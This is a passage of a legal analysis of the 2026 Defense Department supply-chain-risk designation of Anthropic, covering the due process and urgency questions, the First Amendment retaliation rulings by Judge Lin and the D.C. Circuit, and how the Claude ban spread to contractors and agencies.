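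The government argued that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration or go to court afterward. Lin accepted that this can be enough in a real emergency, but she found no emergency here. The government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with Claude in the middle of an operation. Its remaining fear was that a future version might contain a hidden flaw, but the Department decides when to install a new version, so it had time to notify the company by letter first.

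Section 3252 lets officials limit what they disclose about a designation, and the government argued that this satisfied due process. But it offered no evidence that sensitive information had prevented it from notifying Anthropic, and it later filed the entire administrative record on the court's public docket.

Lin expected many Section 3252 designations to be lawful without advance notice, because there is an emergency, because the target is a foreign actor without due process rights, or because it is a hostile party that does little federal business. The last category is awkward because a company may want to dispute that it is hostile, and officials should not be able to skip the hearing by assuming that it is. This problem did not arise in Anthropic's case, since the company is American and had substantial government business.

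### The milder measures nobody discussed

When the supplier may never get to argue for a milder measure, officials are supposed to consider one themselves and explain to Congress why it would not work, which partly substitutes for a hearing.

Hegseth signed a statement that no less restrictive measure was available. Lin found nothing to show that anyone had considered one. Michael's memorandum did not discuss alternatives, and the six letters to congressional committees were identical and contained no explanation. In a declaration written for the lawsuit, Michael said the Department had considered less restrictive measures, but he did not name any.

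The Department had fairly obvious alternatives. It could have accepted Amodei's offer to help it switch suppliers, or kept Claude out of weapons and command systems while leaving it in office software. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, gave the simplest alternative at the appeals court hearing in May, telling the judges that the government can just not buy a model that does not meet its needs, Bloomberg Government reported.

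In court, the Department's lawyers argued that the ordinary tools would not cover Anthropic when it was a subcontractor. This is a decent argument, but it does not appear in Michael's memorandum, and a court reviewing an agency's decision looks at the reasons officials had when they made it.

Another problem was who assessed the risk. The Department's regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael did it himself while negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He explained that reorganizations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for AI supply-chain assessments, although the Department had not changed the regulation. He may well have known more about AI than his intelligence counterpart, but he had a stake in the negotiation. An assessor from outside it would have been more likely to ask how Anthropic could switch off a model it could not reach.

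Michael did not finish his memorandum until one business day after Hegseth's post. The record contains one earlier document, a due diligence report that an outside vendor prepared on February 26, two days after Hegseth's ultimatum. According to Lin, the report contained no evidence of the risks that Michael described.

The government called all these errors harmless and said there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action". Lin answered that a man committed to a decision might still change his mind if he had better information. She also refused to guess what Congress would have done with a proper explanation.

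This part of her ruling is sound, but it offers little protection. A page of reasons might have satisfied the requirement, and officials who have read her opinion will probably write one next time. The D.C. Circuit demanded less under Section 4713. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could choose a clean break over reviewing each use, which comes close to treating a milder measure as unavailable whenever it would take a lot of work.

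### The urgent route in the D.C. Circuit

Hegseth bypassed Section 4713's 30-day response period by using the exception for urgent national security interests. In April, the three appeals judges listed the meaning of urgency among the "novel and difficult questions" in the case, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. They still declined to suspend the designation, partly because they did not want to manage how the Department obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

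In September the D.C. Circuit majority upheld Hegseth's immediate action and rejected the due process claim. It held that the Department had "promptly notified" Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given the company a fair opportunity to contest it.

Whether the notice was prompt depends on whether the letter or the determination counts as notice. Anthropic received the letter on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determination. According to Anthropic's opening brief, it did not get the determination until March 19, ten days after filing suit. Its chance to contest the exclusion ended on June 3, when the Department reaffirmed the designation. Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, reported that the company then challenged that decision too, to protect its position in the first case. The court combined the two cases.

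*Hesai* came out while the judges were still deliberating. The D.C. Circuit's docket shows that Anthropic sent it to them the next day and the government replied a week later. A panel of that court has to follow an earlier panel's decision, so the two outcomes need reconciling. The obvious difference is that Congress wrote an emergency exception into Section 4713 and Hegseth invoked it, whereas nobody had shown an urgent need to list Hesai without warning. Anthropic also eventually got an answer to its objections. If the emergency was real, the September ruling fits reasonably well with the older cases, which let the government act first when it has a specific reason.

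The evidence for an emergency is weak. The Department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months while phasing it out. A 30-day response period starting in early March would have ended in early April, with most of the phase-out still to come. The Department had also worked under Anthropic's two limits since 2024. On the day the notice arrived, Michael told Amodei that they were close to a deal.

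The long phase-out does not settle whether the removal was urgent. A military may have to keep using a product it distrusts because it has no replacement ready, which is a reason to start replacing it at once. A month's delay could matter during a war, and each new contract that included Claude would also have made it harder to remove.

These points justify starting the removal quickly, but the Department could have done that without designating anybody. It could have stopped ordering Claude and asked its main contractors to hold off on new uses while Anthropic prepared its answer. It could also have sent Anthropic the memorandum on March 2 and asked for a reply within the week. Section 4713 lets an agency head postpone notice only as far as the emergency requires, and it is hard to see what danger a short exchange of letters would have created. Anthropic had no assets to move out of reach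 if warned, and by the Department's own account, it wanted Anthropic to keep working during the transition.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic argues in its October petition for rehearing that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Anthropic also claims that the panel's decision conflicts with the D.C. Circuit's own precedents and with Lin's ruling. The full court may find the notice argument easier to accept than the one about hostile intent. The judges could hold that an agency head has to show why a particular emergency left no time for notice, without deciding what "manipulate" means. But Anthropic might not gain much from such a ruling. The Department would say that it had already heard the company's objections and rejected them in June, and the court could leave the designation in place, as it did with Hesai's listing.

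The question matters more for the next lab. If judges accept an agency head's word that a matter is urgent, suppliers get 30 days' notice only when the agency is willing to wait. An official negotiating with a lab could then credibly threaten to exclude it within days.

### Whether an earlier answer would have changed anything

There is good evidence that a reply from Anthropic would have changed the Department's reasoning. On March 17, in a declaration for Lin's court, Michael repeated his memorandum's main claim, calling it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he filed a second declaration that omitted this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were saying real-time access was not the Department's "true concern".

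An Anthropic engineer could have explained in one meeting why the company cannot access a deployed model. The government complained to Lin that Anthropic should have sent its technical evidence to the Department rather than to the court. She pointed out that the company had not known what it needed to rebut until it sued.

It is much less clear that a reply would have changed the decision. Hegseth ended his February 27 post, "This decision is final." The Department heard Anthropic's objections in the spring and reaffirmed the designation anyway. When the claim about shutting Claude down failed, the government kept the designation and relied on its distrust of Anthropic instead.

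The June decision is an imperfect test, because it came after Hegseth had publicly committed himself and while his lawyers were defending him in two courts. Officials find it easier to drop a proposal than to reverse an announcement. If Anthropic had seen the memorandum in late February, someone in the Department might have noticed that the central technical claim was wrong before the Secretary signed anything. The extra month might also have been long enough to finish the contract the two sides were still drafting.

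Courts sometimes conclude that notice would have made no difference. In *Al Haramain* (2012), the Ninth Circuit found that the Treasury had violated the due process rights of an Islamic charity in Oregon when it froze the charity's assets, but upheld the designation because it was confident that better notice would not have changed the result. The government would need similar confidence about Anthropic, which is hard to claim because it changed its own argument within a few weeks.

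The value of a hearing also depends on what the government has to prove. If it needs a reason to fear covert sabotage, as Lin held under Section 3252, a supplier can answer with facts about access, testing and updates. Under Katsas's reading of Section 4713, the restrictions that Anthropic admits building into Claude are enough. Anthropic could still have argued that the exclusion was unnecessary or too broad, and perhaps persuaded the Department to exempt some contractors. But it would have had nothing to correct on the central point, and its most effective reply would have been to accept the Department's terms.

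## When exclusion punishes a company for its views

Anthropic refused the Department's terms and then told the public why. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for criticizing it, but both sides agreed that the Department could stop buying from a supplier that rejected its terms. The speech claim therefore depended on whether the government was reacting to the criticism or the refusal. Lin concluded that it was the criticism, but the D.C. Circuit found that it was the refusal.

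### The retaliation test

Lin used the version of the test that applies in the western states. A company has to prove three things:

1. It did something the Constitution protects, such as criticizing a government policy.
2. The government responded in a way that would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing.
3. The protected activity was a substantial motivating factor in the government's response.

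The second element concerns a hypothetical ordinary speaker, so a company that goes on talking can still win.

Even if the company proves all three, the government can still win by showing that it would have done the same thing anyway. The Supreme Court set out this defense in *Mt. Healthy* (1977), a case about an Ohio teacher whose school declined to rehire him after he called a radio station about a staff dress code and, separately, made obscene gestures at students. The Court did not want him to lose his job because of the call, but it held that the school could still let him go if it would have done so for the gestures alone.

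The government argued that it excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its speech. For that defense to succeed, officials have to show that they would have excluded the company without the speech, not just that they could have.

### When the government is the customer

Courts let the government restrict its employees' speech more than the public's. In *Pickering* (1968), a school board dismissed a teacher for writing to a newspaper about how the board raised and spent money. The Supreme Court ruled for the teacher, but it told judges to weigh an employee's interest in speaking on matters of public concern against the employer's interest in getting its work done.

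*Umbehr* (1996) extended this balance to contractors. Keen Umbehr hauled trash for a Kansas county and often criticized its commissioners, who ended his contract. The Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors like him. It did not decide whether a company bidding for its first contract is protected, but the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin's, has applied the balance to a refusal to award contracts.

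A military customer can have a real interest in keeping disputes with a supplier private. Negotiations are harder if the other side conducts them through the press, and a supplier that discusses one disagreement in public might later disclose something more sensitive. Michael complained that Anthropic was using the talks for public relations, but Hegseth was doing something similar. News reports in early 2026 quoted him saying, in reference to the talks with Anthropic, that the Department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

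### Pressure through other companies

Officials can also punish a speaker by pressuring the businesses it relies on. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties to the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she had also privately offered to be lenient about unrelated violations by the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups.

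In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the NRA's allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Officials may criticize a group and urge others to avoid it, but they may not use threats against others to punish the group for its views.

This precedent is the closest to Hegseth's secondary boycott, but one difference favors the Department. A buyer can normally tell its suppliers what to put in the product. That power covers an order to keep Claude out of a targeting system the Department is buying, but not an order to stop using Claude for a private customer. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) based its free-speech argument in the D.C. Circuit on this distinction, saying that the Department had imposed unconstitutional conditions outside the relevant contracting.

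The foundation cited a 2013 Supreme Court decision about groups that received federal money to fight AIDS abroad. Congress had required them to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the requirement because the government may decide what its money pays for but may not use it to control what recipients say outside the program. By that reasoning, an "all lawful uses" clause is probably a valid condition of a sale, since it governs how the buyer uses what it bought. A demand that covers the rest of a company's business is much harder to justify.

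The government later conceded that Hegseth's post had no legal effect, but that does not fully resolve the objection under *Vullo*, which was about threats. A contractor who read the post on February 27 had good reason to take it as a threat.

### Lin's evidence of motive

The government's first defense in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was that "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue", because everything Anthropic said was connected to a contract negotiation. Lin rejected this argument, citing *Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court refused to treat pressure on a group's business relationships as unrelated to speech. She also relied on *Janus* (2018), a union-fee case in which the Court treated a union's bargaining with a state as speech of great public concern. She wrote that Amodei had been discussing how far the government should go with powerful AI,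 not merely one contract.

The government did not dispute the second element. Lin cited a brief by 38 people working at major AI companies, who warned that the measures would "chill open deliberation" among those best placed to understand how the technology could be misused. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit in their personal capacities. These briefs deserve some weight because some signatories work for companies that compete with Anthropic and could gain from its exclusion. The briefs only offer predictions about what others might stop saying, but the second element requires no more than that.

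Civil-liberties groups of different political leanings took Anthropic's side. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) filed in Lin's court with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute and two other groups. In the D.C. Circuit, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported Anthropic's request to suspend the designation (*Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026). TechNet and three other trade groups argued in the same court that the government's actions threatened their members' freedom of speech.

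Both courts accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that exclusion was a serious penalty, so the case came down to motive.

Lin started with the language of the February posts, which attacked Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology. Both Trump and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took the accusation to be about public pressure, since the private talks had been polite and Amodei had offered to help the Department leave. That reading is open to doubt because Trump next accused Anthropic of trying to make the Department obey its terms of service, which sounds more like a complaint about the contract.

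Michael's memorandum is better evidence because it was written to set out the security case. One reason he gave for distrusting Anthropic was that it had "opted to publicly spat with DoW", and he cited public statements by Amodei and others. He also wrote that Anthropic's conduct in the press had raised its risk level. He would have had no need to mention the press if he had been worried only about a contract clause.

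Lin also noted that the government announced the penalty on social media before making the required findings, which she thought made little sense except as a way to make a public example of Anthropic. Nothing in the record described the company as untrustworthy or as a supply-chain risk until the disagreement was in the news. The government cited an earlier email in which Michael mentioned "trust", but he was asking Anthropic to trust the Department.

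The leaked memo that Michael cited in a court declaration did not help the government's case. In the memo, written to his staff on February 27, Amodei said that some of OpenAI's and the Department's messaging was "just straight up lies", and that the Department disfavored Anthropic partly for not supporting Trump. Lin found no sign that officials had seen the memo before Hegseth signed the designation, so it could not have been one of his reasons. Citing it was also hard to reconcile with the government's position that Anthropic's opinions were irrelevant.

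### Would the government have acted anyway?

The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without making a public statement. Lin rejected this argument for three reasons, some stronger than others.

She pointed out that by the summer, government lawyers were saying Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this as a concession that signing the clause on February 27 would not have saved the company. But the lawyers made that argument months later, and Hegseth's ultimatum of February 24 strongly suggests that signing would have prevented the designation, at least for a time.

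Her second reason was that the Department had worked under Anthropic's limits for two years and praised the company throughout. This shows that the limits alone did not alarm anyone before 2026. It is weaker evidence about what happened afterward, because Hegseth's January memorandum had changed the Department's policy for every AI supplier.

The third reason is the strongest. Lin described how, inside the government, Michael was still trading contract drafts while Hegseth prepared and announced a public penalty. Imposing a penalty while a deal looks close is odd if the contract was the whole problem. She thought the record plausibly showed that officials would have quietly made a deal once they had punished Anthropic in public.

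The breadth of the penalties also suggests punishment. The Department's quarrel over one clause cannot explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude. Lin held that the *Pickering* balance did not apply, because a permanent ban across the government and a boycott by private companies were acts of a government ruling the public rather than those of a customer. She also considered making an example of a company a form of regulation, because it is meant to change how other companies behave. The government's lawyer conceded that actions beyond starting or ending contracts fall outside *Pickering*.

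Lin applied the balance anyway and reached the same result, because the penalties went far beyond what a hypothetical risk of tampering could justify. She had to distinguish a 2026 Ninth Circuit decision that had upheld an executive order against federal employee unions despite hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points. That order itself contained no retaliatory language, and the appeals court believed the President would have issued it regardless. In Anthropic's case, the orders themselves contained the hostile language.

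At the hearing she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the President. The government's lawyer declined to say yes or no. Thayer thought she had underrated the Department's needs, but agreed that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

### The D.C. Circuit's answer

Katsas used a similar test and agreed with Lin on the first two elements. But he found no causal connection between the speech and the exclusion, according to the passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Henderson would have decided for Anthropic under the statute and did not decide the speech question.

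Katsas's main evidence was the timeline. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Department had still awarded it a large contract and tried to expand the relationship. When Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for safeguards on AI weapons in democracies, the Department kept negotiating, and it acted only when the talks failed. Katsas thought that officials' insults are seldom a sound basis for judging whether their actions are lawful, and that Hegseth's post in any case "squarely addresses" the refusal. He concluded that the "nub of this dispute was contractual".

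Hegseth's ultimatum supports him. Hegseth issued it two days before Amodei's public statement, did not ask Anthropic to stop talking, and then did roughly what he had threatened.

But the timeline is weaker evidence about the speech that concerned Lin. General advocacy of AI safety did not harm the Department, so the fact that the Department tolerated it does not show how it would react to a supplier criticizing it by name in the middle of a negotiation. Katsas described the statement of February 26 as a "final, public refusal", but it was also Anthropic's most prominent criticism of the Department's demand. The penalty that followed a day later could have been a response to either the refusal or the criticism. The post can be read as a complaint about contract terms, but Michael's remarks about the press are harder to read that way.

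The two rulings conflict less than their language suggests. Katsas was reviewing only the exclusion under Section 4713, which covers the Department and its supply chain. Lin also had to explain the government-wide ban and the boycott, which the contract dispute explains poorly. The burden of proof probably mattered as well. When officials have mixed motives, the government has to prove it would have acted regardless of the company's speech only if the judge first finds that the speech played a substantial part.

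### The law firms

In 2025 President Trump issued executive orders against several large law firms, including Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. He objected to their clients, their lawyers and their diversity programs. He directed agencies to suspend the lawyers' security clearances, restrict their access to federal buildings and, where the law allowed, end contracts on which the firms had worked. He also required government contractors to disclose any business they did with the firms. Hiring one of these firms could therefore put a contractor's government work at risk, much as using Claude could for a defense supplier in 2026.

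These four firms sued, and in May and June 2025 four different trial judges in Washington permanently blocked the orders. The judges found that the orders were unconstitutional retaliation, although the government invoked national security and its control over clearances. Trial judges' rulings do not bind an appeals court, and the government appealed all four cases to the D.C. Circuit, which later ruled against Anthropic.

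Trump withdrew the order against another firm, Paul Weiss, about a week after issuing it, when the firm promised, among other things, $40 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported. Eight more firms reached agreements without receiving an order. If promises like these were enough to get the order withdrawn, Paul Weiss probably never posed much of a security risk. Michael's remark on March 4 that a deal was close raises the same suspicion about Anthropic's case, though it is weaker there because the clause under negotiation at least concerned how the Department could use Claude.

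The law firms also had an advantage over Anthropic because they had not refused a contract term that the government wanted. The orders listed whom the firms had represented and hired, so the government could not easily substitute a commercial reason for the political one. Anthropic's refusal gave the government a commercial reason, which two appeals judges accepted.

### Is refusing a contract term speech?

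*Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* (Calvert, 2026) describes Anthropic's claim that the government punished it for "publicly expressing—and sticking to" its positions. The law treats expressing a position quite differently from sticking to it.

Refusing a contract term looks mostly like conduct rather than speech. The closest Supreme Court precedent may be *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which law schools had restricted military recruiters to protest the armed forces' exclusion of openly gay people. Congress made equal access for recruiters a condition of federal funding, and the Court unanimously upheld the law. It reasoned that turning recruiters away was not inherently expressive, because an onlooker could not tell whether a school was protesting or had run out of interview rooms. People would understand the protest only if the schools explained it, which they remained free to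 do.

A lab's usage policy might forbid a military use because the lab objects on principle, fears lawsuits or thinks the model isn't good enough. The public can learn the reason only from the lab's explanation. If every refusal counted as protected speech, any supplier that lost a contract over its terms could sue on constitutional grounds, and agencies would find it hard to buy anything on their own terms.

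A safety policy is also partly a public commitment. Anthropic said that dropping its limits would contradict its founding purpose. Lin came close to accepting this, holding that Anthropic engaged in protected speech when it told the Department about its limits and the reasons for them, "privately and publicly". But she never held that the Department had to buy a model with those limits, and her preliminary order in March had left it free to move to other suppliers.

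A lab could argue more broadly that deciding what a model will and won't say is itself expression, like an editor's choice of what to print. Lin did not rule on Anthropic's theories of content and viewpoint discrimination. The broader argument might work for a model's trained refusals, but it fits the two disputed limits poorly because they governed what the military did with Claude rather than what Claude said.

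### A quiet refusal and a public one

Suppose a lab rejects the "any lawful use" clause in a one-line email and says nothing to anyone else. If the Department then designates it, the lab will have little chance of winning a speech claim in either court, because it has expressed no view on a public question and officials can truthfully say they acted on the refusal. The lab would have to rely on the statute and on due process.

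A second lab that rejected the clause and published its reasons would have protected speech to point to. Before a judge like Lin, it could win if officials had put their irritation in writing. Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, the refusal alone can explain the designation, so publishing may add little legal protection while annoying the Department. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the ruling could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Department. The risk is greater because the Department can choose to act under Section 4713, where challenges go to the D.C. Circuit.

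A lab would have the strongest speech claim if it signed the clause and then criticized it publicly. If the lab were then excluded, the Department could not cite a refusal to sign, and Katsas's reasoning would help the lab, but the lab would already have given up its policy by signing.

Lin's ruling also depended on officials being unusually frank. A Secretary who wanted to punish a critic could say nothing on social media and sign a memorandum that mentioned only the disputed clause. The best evidence against him would then be how he treated a company that refused the same clause in private. If the Department merely stopped buying from that company but designated the public critic a supply-chain risk, a judge would have good reason to conclude that the designation was punishment for speaking publicly. Anthropic could not make this comparison because, by Hegseth's account, no other vendor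 had raised its concerns.

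## How exclusion spreads to contractors and customers

Most of the companies that had to remove Claude from their work in 2026 had taken no part in Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. Some had built products on Claude. Others employed programmers who used it, or bought software from a company whose programmers did. Much of the harm an exclusion does to a lab comes from the decisions of companies like these. Some of them dropped Claude before anyone had told them exactly what the law required.

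### Three circles of a contractor's business

A contractor's dealings with an AI lab fall into three categories, based on how closely they relate to defense work. The first is products it supplies to the Defense Department, such as an intelligence platform that sends analysts' questions to Claude. The second is tools it uses for defense work but does not deliver, such as a coding assistant. The third is its unrelated business, which might include selling a version of the same platform to banks.

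Only Hegseth's secondary boycott covered all three. It banned "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which included selling to the company as well as buying from it. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from large cloud companies that also hold defense contracts, so if they had fully complied, Anthropic could have struggled to run Claude for anyone. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), technology trade groups told the D.C. Circuit that their members could not tell whether a cloud platform would have to stop offering Claude even to customers with no connection to the government.

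The government later conceded that no statute authorized the boycott. It asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, since he had no power to order a boycott. Judge Lin declined. Hegseth had never withdrawn the post, and at a March hearing the government's lawyer had refused to agree to a court order blocking the boycott.

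The Department's main practical instruction, a removal memo from its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, was narrower. Lin dates the memo to March 5, while CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates it to March 6. It gave contractors the same 180 days as the Department's own staff, but required them to stop using Anthropic's products only on work related to defense contracts. The memo therefore covered a contractor's tools as well as its products, but not its unrelated business.

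| Measure | Products supplied to the Department | Tools used for defense work | Unrelated business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, February 27 | Covered, since agencies had to stop using Anthropic's technology | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | Covered | Covered | Covered, without legal authority |
| Section 3252 designation, March 3 | Covered for national security systems | Only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor, according to the government's lawyers | Not covered |
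| Section 4713 determination, March 3 | Covered | Covered on defense contracts, though the outer limit is unclear | Not covered |
| Davies's removal memo, March 5, reissued April 2 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

### How the order reached suppliers

Contracting officers, the officials who manage individual contracts, had 30 days to notify companies of the ban. The companies had to certify full compliance by the end of the 180 days, as Alper reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). A prime contractor cannot certify its own work without knowing what its subcontractors use, so it has to ask them, and they have to ask their own suppliers.

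The government has two standard clauses for this purpose. One goes into requests for bids. According to TechNet, a bidder must make sure that neither its product nor its way of doing the work involves an excluded item. If either does, the bidder must redesign the offer or ask for a waiver. The other, the flow-down clause with the inquiry and reporting duties, goes into the contract itself and covers anything the company uses to perform it.

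It is doubtful whether the second clause applied to Anthropic automatically. Its title refers to FASCSA "orders", which the Federal Acquisition Security Council recommends, and as of April the government had issued none against Anthropic. The trade groups nonetheless treated the clause as the way to carry out a Section 4713 determination. If it did not apply, the Department had to add the ban to its contracts one at a time, which Davies told officials to do anyway. This matters because contractors can try to negotiate a new term or ask the government to pay for the extra work, whereas they have already accepted the duties in an existing clause.

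The order took months to reach some suppliers, which left them little time to comply. Davies reissued her memo on April 2, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline from September 2 to September 29, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The Air Force did not issue its own order until May 21. On July 9, the Air Force Research Laboratory sent contractors a notice asking them to report their use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove the products by September 1. The laboratory set its removal date four weeks before the Department's deadline to leave time for paperwork and contract changes. Some contractors had heard earlier, but a contractor that first learned of the requirement from this notice had 23 days to search its systems and 54 days to remove the products.

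The April memo was almost identical to the first, except that Davies no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". She probably dropped the phrase because Lin had blocked the Section 3252 designation a week earlier but left the Department free to change suppliers, which it could do without calling Anthropic a risk. The new wording made little difference to contractors, who still had to remove Claude.

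The Air Force laboratory's notice was also broader than necessary. According to Breaking Defense, it asked contractors to look for Anthropic's products anywhere in their systems. Taken literally, that includes systems used only for private customers, which the ban no longer covered. The laboratory may have meant only systems connected with its own contracts, but suppliers could not safely assume so.

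A company can receive such a notice without ever having dealt with Anthropic. ACT (2026), a trade association for small software developers, gave the D.C. Circuit the example of a defense prime contractor's supplier that manages its projects with another company's online tool. In the example, the toolmaker's engineers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to rebuild the tool's interface. The supplier does not know this and has no contractual right to find out. If it does find out, it has to decide whether using an interface that Claude helped write counts as using Anthropic's products on a defense contract.

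A contractor would also have trouble getting an exemption. Davies reserved that decision for herself and limited exemptions to "mission-critical activities" with no viable alternative. The part of the Department that wanted the exemption had to submit a plan for managing the risk, so a contractor needed a military customer willing to make the case on its behalf. Under the standard clause, the contractor could have asked for a waiver itself.

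### Agencies, contractors and customers respond

Civilian agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of Trump's post. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to AI. It also removed the company from its main schedule of pre-negotiated contracts, according to *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, a client note from the law firm Venable. The next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorize a Claude model. The Treasury removed Claude within a week, and Department of Homeland Security officials gave instructions to block it with a firewall.

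Some of these agencies passed the ban on to their contractors. State Department staff were told to remove Anthropic as a subcontractor. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work it was funding that used Anthropic's AI.

The government described the agencies' decisions to stop using Anthropic's products as "internal IT housekeeping". Agencies can change their software whenever they like, and they didn't need a supply-chain statute to drop a chatbot. But Lin pointed out that one agency after another had said it was carrying out the President's order. She found that eight civilian agencies had made final decisions to stop using the products, while five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had taken only interim steps. That difference would have mattered little to a contractor deciding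 whether to keep Claude in a product.

One of Anthropic's partners, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The FDA is separate from the Defense Department, so neither of the department's designations applied to that work.

Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported on March 6 that some defense contractors were already cutting ties with Anthropic. Alexander Harstrick, whose firm J2 Ventures invests in defense start-ups, said that ten of its companies had backed away from using Claude for defense work and were replacing it. He told CNBC that most of them held large defense contracts and were "very strict" in interpreting the requirements, as quoted in Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

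Customers with less direct ties to the military were worried too. Anthropic told Lin's court that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with the company. The government did not dispute this. The count is better evidence of confusion than of lost sales, since customers who contacted Anthropic did not necessarily cancel their contracts. It also came from a company trying to prove that it had suffered harm.

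The trade groups told the D.C. Circuit about terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and companies that had to rebuild products they had already tested. Military officials were asking the groups' members to comply within days or weeks, despite the 180-day deadline. The groups did not name the companies or estimate the damage in dollars, so outsiders can't check how common these problems were. But some of these companies compete with Anthropic and had no obvious reason to exaggerate on its behalf.

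The trade groups' account challenges one part of the appeals court's reasoning. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation on April 8, it weighed the military's needs against "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to MeriTalk. The groups filed their brief two weeks later. If contractors had to redesign their products, the harm extended beyond one company, though the court might well have decided that the military's needs still outweighed it.

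### Removing Claude from the military's own systems

The Department found removal difficult too. When Davies wrote her first memo, Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Department's classified systems, and the military was using Claude in the war with Iran, mainly to sort through intelligence reports. Davies prioritized systems for critical missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defense. In mid-March the Department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving those operations to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

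The removal continued after Lin's August ruling. A week later, a senior defense official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026). On September 11, the Department expected to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). By early October, it said it had stopped using the company's products, including in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for military intelligence and targeting.

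That announcement is good evidence about the Department's own systems but much weaker evidence about its suppliers, because the Department depended on them to report their own use. The Air Force laboratory collected its reports through an online form. A company that missed Claude inside a vendor's software would have unknowingly filed a wrong report, and the laboratory would have had no easy way to notice the error.

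### What section 889 suggests about the cost

Venable noted that Section 889 and the boycott both cover a contractor's whole business, and Section 889 is the best guide to what such a ban costs. To keep its federal contracts, a company has to search for the banned Chinese equipment in offices and networks that no federal employee uses, replace what it finds unless an exception applies, and vouch for the result. It has to do this even if the government is a minor customer.

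Finding Claude would be harder in one respect than finding a router, which is a physical object with its maker's name on it. A company can list its Claude accounts, but the list doesn't show where the model's work ended up or whether the company's suppliers used Claude. Replacing Claude is often easier, though. A programmer can switch to another lab's coding assistant in an afternoon, while new network equipment has to be bought, delivered and installed.

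Replacing the model is expensive for companies that have built products around it. Some of the trade groups' members would need at least six months of development to reach the level of security they had with Claude, and many had found no workable substitute for some tasks. Companies also had less warning than they did about the restrictions on Chinese equipment. ACT pointed out that Congress and several agencies introduced those restrictions over several years and often asked for public comment first. A small developer could anticipate them and buy different equipment when the old equipment wore out.

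### An example: code that Claude helped to write

Suppose a 40-person company writes flight-simulator software for the Air Force as a subcontractor. It also sells flight schools a civilian version that uses mostly the same code. For the past year, its programmers have written and tested much of that code with Claude Code. The finished simulator does not contain Claude or connect to it. The prime contractor now forwards the company a notice to report and remove all Anthropic products.

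The company can start with its invoices and account records, which show who has been using Claude. It should then check for Claude in other companies' software. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, another law firm's advice to contractors, recommends checking online services, developer tools and "AI copilots" as well as direct use. Some vendors will quickly say whether their product uses Claude, but others won't know which model it currently relies on or won't want to say.

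Tracing the code is much harder. Claude Code produces the same plain text a person would type, and programmers often edit it afterward. Unless they labeled each change at the time, the company may be unable to tell which lines came from the model. Tracing is harder still for the simulator's open-source packages, which volunteers around the world maintain. ACT describes a defense contractor's developer who depends on more than 800 such packages and cannot know which ones someone has debugged with Claude.

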